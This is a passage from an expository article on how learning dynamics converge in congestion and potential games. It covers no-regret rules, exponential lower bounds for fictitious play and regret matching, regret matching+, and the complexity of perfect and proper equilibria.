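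The most damaging objection in practice is that real delays have few digits. If delays are whole numbers up to 10,000, for example, the bound n·m·D is polynomial, so premise 2 is true for ordinary selfish play. The argument works only if the number of digits in the delays grows with the size of the game, and drivers can't perceive differences that small.

The argument rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence to exact equilibria, but it does not imply that traffic will fail to settle.

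### What learning achieves

A player's regret is her total cost so far minus what it would have been if she had always used the best single strategy in hindsight. A rule has no regret if her average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the other players do.

If all players use such rules, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over states from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one strategy while the others played the strategies drawn for them. The distribution of past play is within ε of this condition once every player's average regret is at most ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds for standard rules. With 1,000 strategies and an error of 1% of the range of costs, the usual bound for the multiplicative weights rule (described below) is about 69,000 rounds.

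This condition is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the two drivers cycle through the states (a, a), (a, b), (b, b) and (b, a). Each driver's delay averages 1.5, the same as if that driver had always taken a or always taken b. So neither has any regret, even though they share a road in every other round. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) notes that coarse correlated equilibria can even include strategies that are worse than another strategy in every state.

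They design a rule that has no regret and also leads to Nash equilibria. Their drivers learn the delays only on the roads they used, which is called semi-bandit feedback. Trying out every route could take exponentially long, so each driver keeps one probability per road instead of one per route. In each round, she does the following:

1. She writes her road probabilities as a mixture of at most m + 1 routes, where m is the number of roads, and draws one of them.
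2. She uses the observed delays to estimate the slope of her cost, and takes a gradient step.
3. She adjusts the result so that it again describes a mixture of routes and gives every useful road a minimum probability.

If everyone does this, the drivers reach a mixed equilibrium with additive error ε within the order of n^6.5·m⁷/ε⁵ rounds. The guarantee is for the average over all rounds, so most rounds are close to equilibrium but the last one need not be. With 10 drivers, 20 roads and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4 × 10²⁰ rounds before constants, so the bound shows only that the time is polynomial. This result is consistent with CLS-completeness, because an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would require an exponential number of rounds.

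### Rules that remember too much

Some well-known learning rules are slow even in tiny games with small numbers. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the frequencies with which the others have used their strategies so far. Monderer and Shapley proved that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every potential game. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, showed how long this can take. In their game, one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number where they meet:

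| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 to 11 form a spiral, and consecutive numbers share a row or a column. Larger versions add more rings. The only pure equilibrium is at 11, and players who start at 1 and best-respond to the current state reach it in ten moves.

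Fictitious play follows the same spiral, but it waits at every number. When the row player moves to row 5, for example, column 6 has already earned 15 in total and column 2 has earned nothing. Against row 5, column 2 earns 5 per round and column 6 earns 4, so column 2 needs 15 rounds to catch up. The waiting times grow because each new strategy has to overtake a larger total. If players break every tie in favour of the new strategy, the waits are:

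| Payoff | Rounds spent there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 76 |
| 6 | 455 |
| 7 | 3,186 |
| 8 | 25,487 |
| 9 | 229,384 |
| 10 | 2,293,839 |

The players therefore need more than 2.5 million rounds to reach 11. When each player has n strategies, the paper's lower bound is on the order of 4ⁿ·((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ rounds under any tie-breaking rule, or about 3 × 10³⁰ for n = 20.

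This bound requires no assumption about PLS. The equilibrium is still easy to find by looking for the largest number in the table. The bound also shows that learning can be slow even when the numbers are small enough to guarantee that improvement steps end quickly.

With more players, fictitious play can be slower still. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) give each of n players two strategies and choose a path through the 2ⁿ states that never passes next to an earlier part of itself. For n = 3, one such path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Every player's payoff is the current state's position on the path, or 0 if the state is off the path. Fictitious play stays at position k for at least (k − 1)! rounds, and some of these paths contain a constant fraction of all 2ⁿ states, so the total number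 of rounds is doubly exponential in n. An improvement path in such a game has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, and fictitious play takes longer because it stays in the same states for many rounds.

The paper also covers "follow the regularised leader", a family of rules in which players favour strategies with high past payoffs but spread their probability over several. One such rule is multiplicative weights, where a strategy's probability grows exponentially with its accumulated payoff. On a version of the spiral with m strategies per player, these rules can take at least 2 to the order of m·log m rounds to get within 1/poly(m) of an equilibrium, so accepting a moderate additive error does not help them either.

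Regret matching has the same weakness. A strategy's accumulated regret is how much more the player would have earned by always using it. The player ignores strategies with negative regret and chooses each of the others with a probability proportional to its regret. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) uses a spiral that runs the other way. For four strategies, its rows are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0, 4), (0, 6, 7, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 3). An extra row and column with two entries of 1/2 lead the players to the start of the spiral.

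While the players are on the outer part of the spiral, the inner strategies would earn nothing, so the players' regret for not playing them becomes very negative. When one of these strategies finally becomes the best choice, the player can't use it until its regret rises above zero. With 20 strategies in the spiral, getting within 1/42 of an equilibrium takes more than 10³¹ rounds. Regret matching is still a no-regret algorithm, so in such games players reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium quickly but need exponentially many rounds to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

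A small change removes the delay. Regret matching⁺ resets negative regrets to zero after every round, so a strategy that was bad in the past can come into use as soon as it is good. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues prove that if players take turns and skip updates when they could gain at most ε, they reach an equilibrium with error ε in at most

1 + (m · range of the potential)² / ε⁴

rounds in every potential game. With ten strategies, a range of 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about a million.

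Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, improve the dependence on ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². They show that when a player updates, her vector of regrets grows in length by at most √(m − 1) times the improvement in the potential. The potential has a limited range, so her total regret stays bounded however long play lasts. With ten strategies and a range of 1, it never exceeds 3. The players again have to take turns. If they don't skip small updates, the bound also depends on how small their first positive regrets are.

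### Equilibria that survive mistakes

Players who learn or experiment sometimes use strategies they would not choose deliberately, and some equilibria are no longer equilibria when this can happen. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both receive 1 if both choose left and 0 otherwise. If both choose right, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose left by mistake, left is better.

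A perfect equilibrium is a limit, as ε goes to zero, of equilibria in games where every player must use each of her strategies with probability at least ε. In the example, only the state where both players choose left qualifies. A proper equilibrium also requires that players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones.

Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium of a potential game with a short description is PLS-complete, so it is no harder than finding an ordinary pure equilibrium. Their local search treats ε as a symbol and each payoff as a polynomial in ε. It compares two strategies by their constant terms, then breaks ties by the coefficients of ε, and so on, which gives the right answer for every sufficiently small ε.

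The fast convergence of matroid games also extends to perfect equilibria, but only if all players have the same strategies. Otherwise, the expected delay on a resource can depend on who uses it, because different players are likely to end up there by mistake, and the game with mistakes may not be a congestion game. For road networks where everyone travels between the same two points, a symbolic version of the minimum-cost flow algorithm finds a perfect equilibrium in polynomial time.

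The possibility of mistakes can greatly lengthen or shorten play. In one game, three players vote on which side of the cut to place each vertex of a Local Max-Cut instance, with a small penalty for disagreement. Ordinary best responses soon make almost every vote unanimous, and play stops because no single player can change a unanimous result. If players allow for mistakes, each vote might be decisive, so they carry out the local search for a cut, which can take exponentially many steps.

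In another game, two additional players can end the search by both choosing a new option that gives everyone a large reward. Neither gains by choosing it alone, so ordinary best-response play can continue for exponentially many steps. Even a small chance that the other will choose it by mistake leads both of them to choose it, and play then ends quickly.

Finding a mixed perfect or proper equilibrium of a pairwise coordination game is CLS-complete, as is finding a mixed Nash equilibrium. Checking whether a state is a perfect equilibrium can be harder than finding one. If three players have the same interests and a table lists all their payoffs, it is easy to find a perfect equilibrium by looking for the best entry in the version of the game where players sometimes make mistakes. But deciding whether a given pure state is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard.
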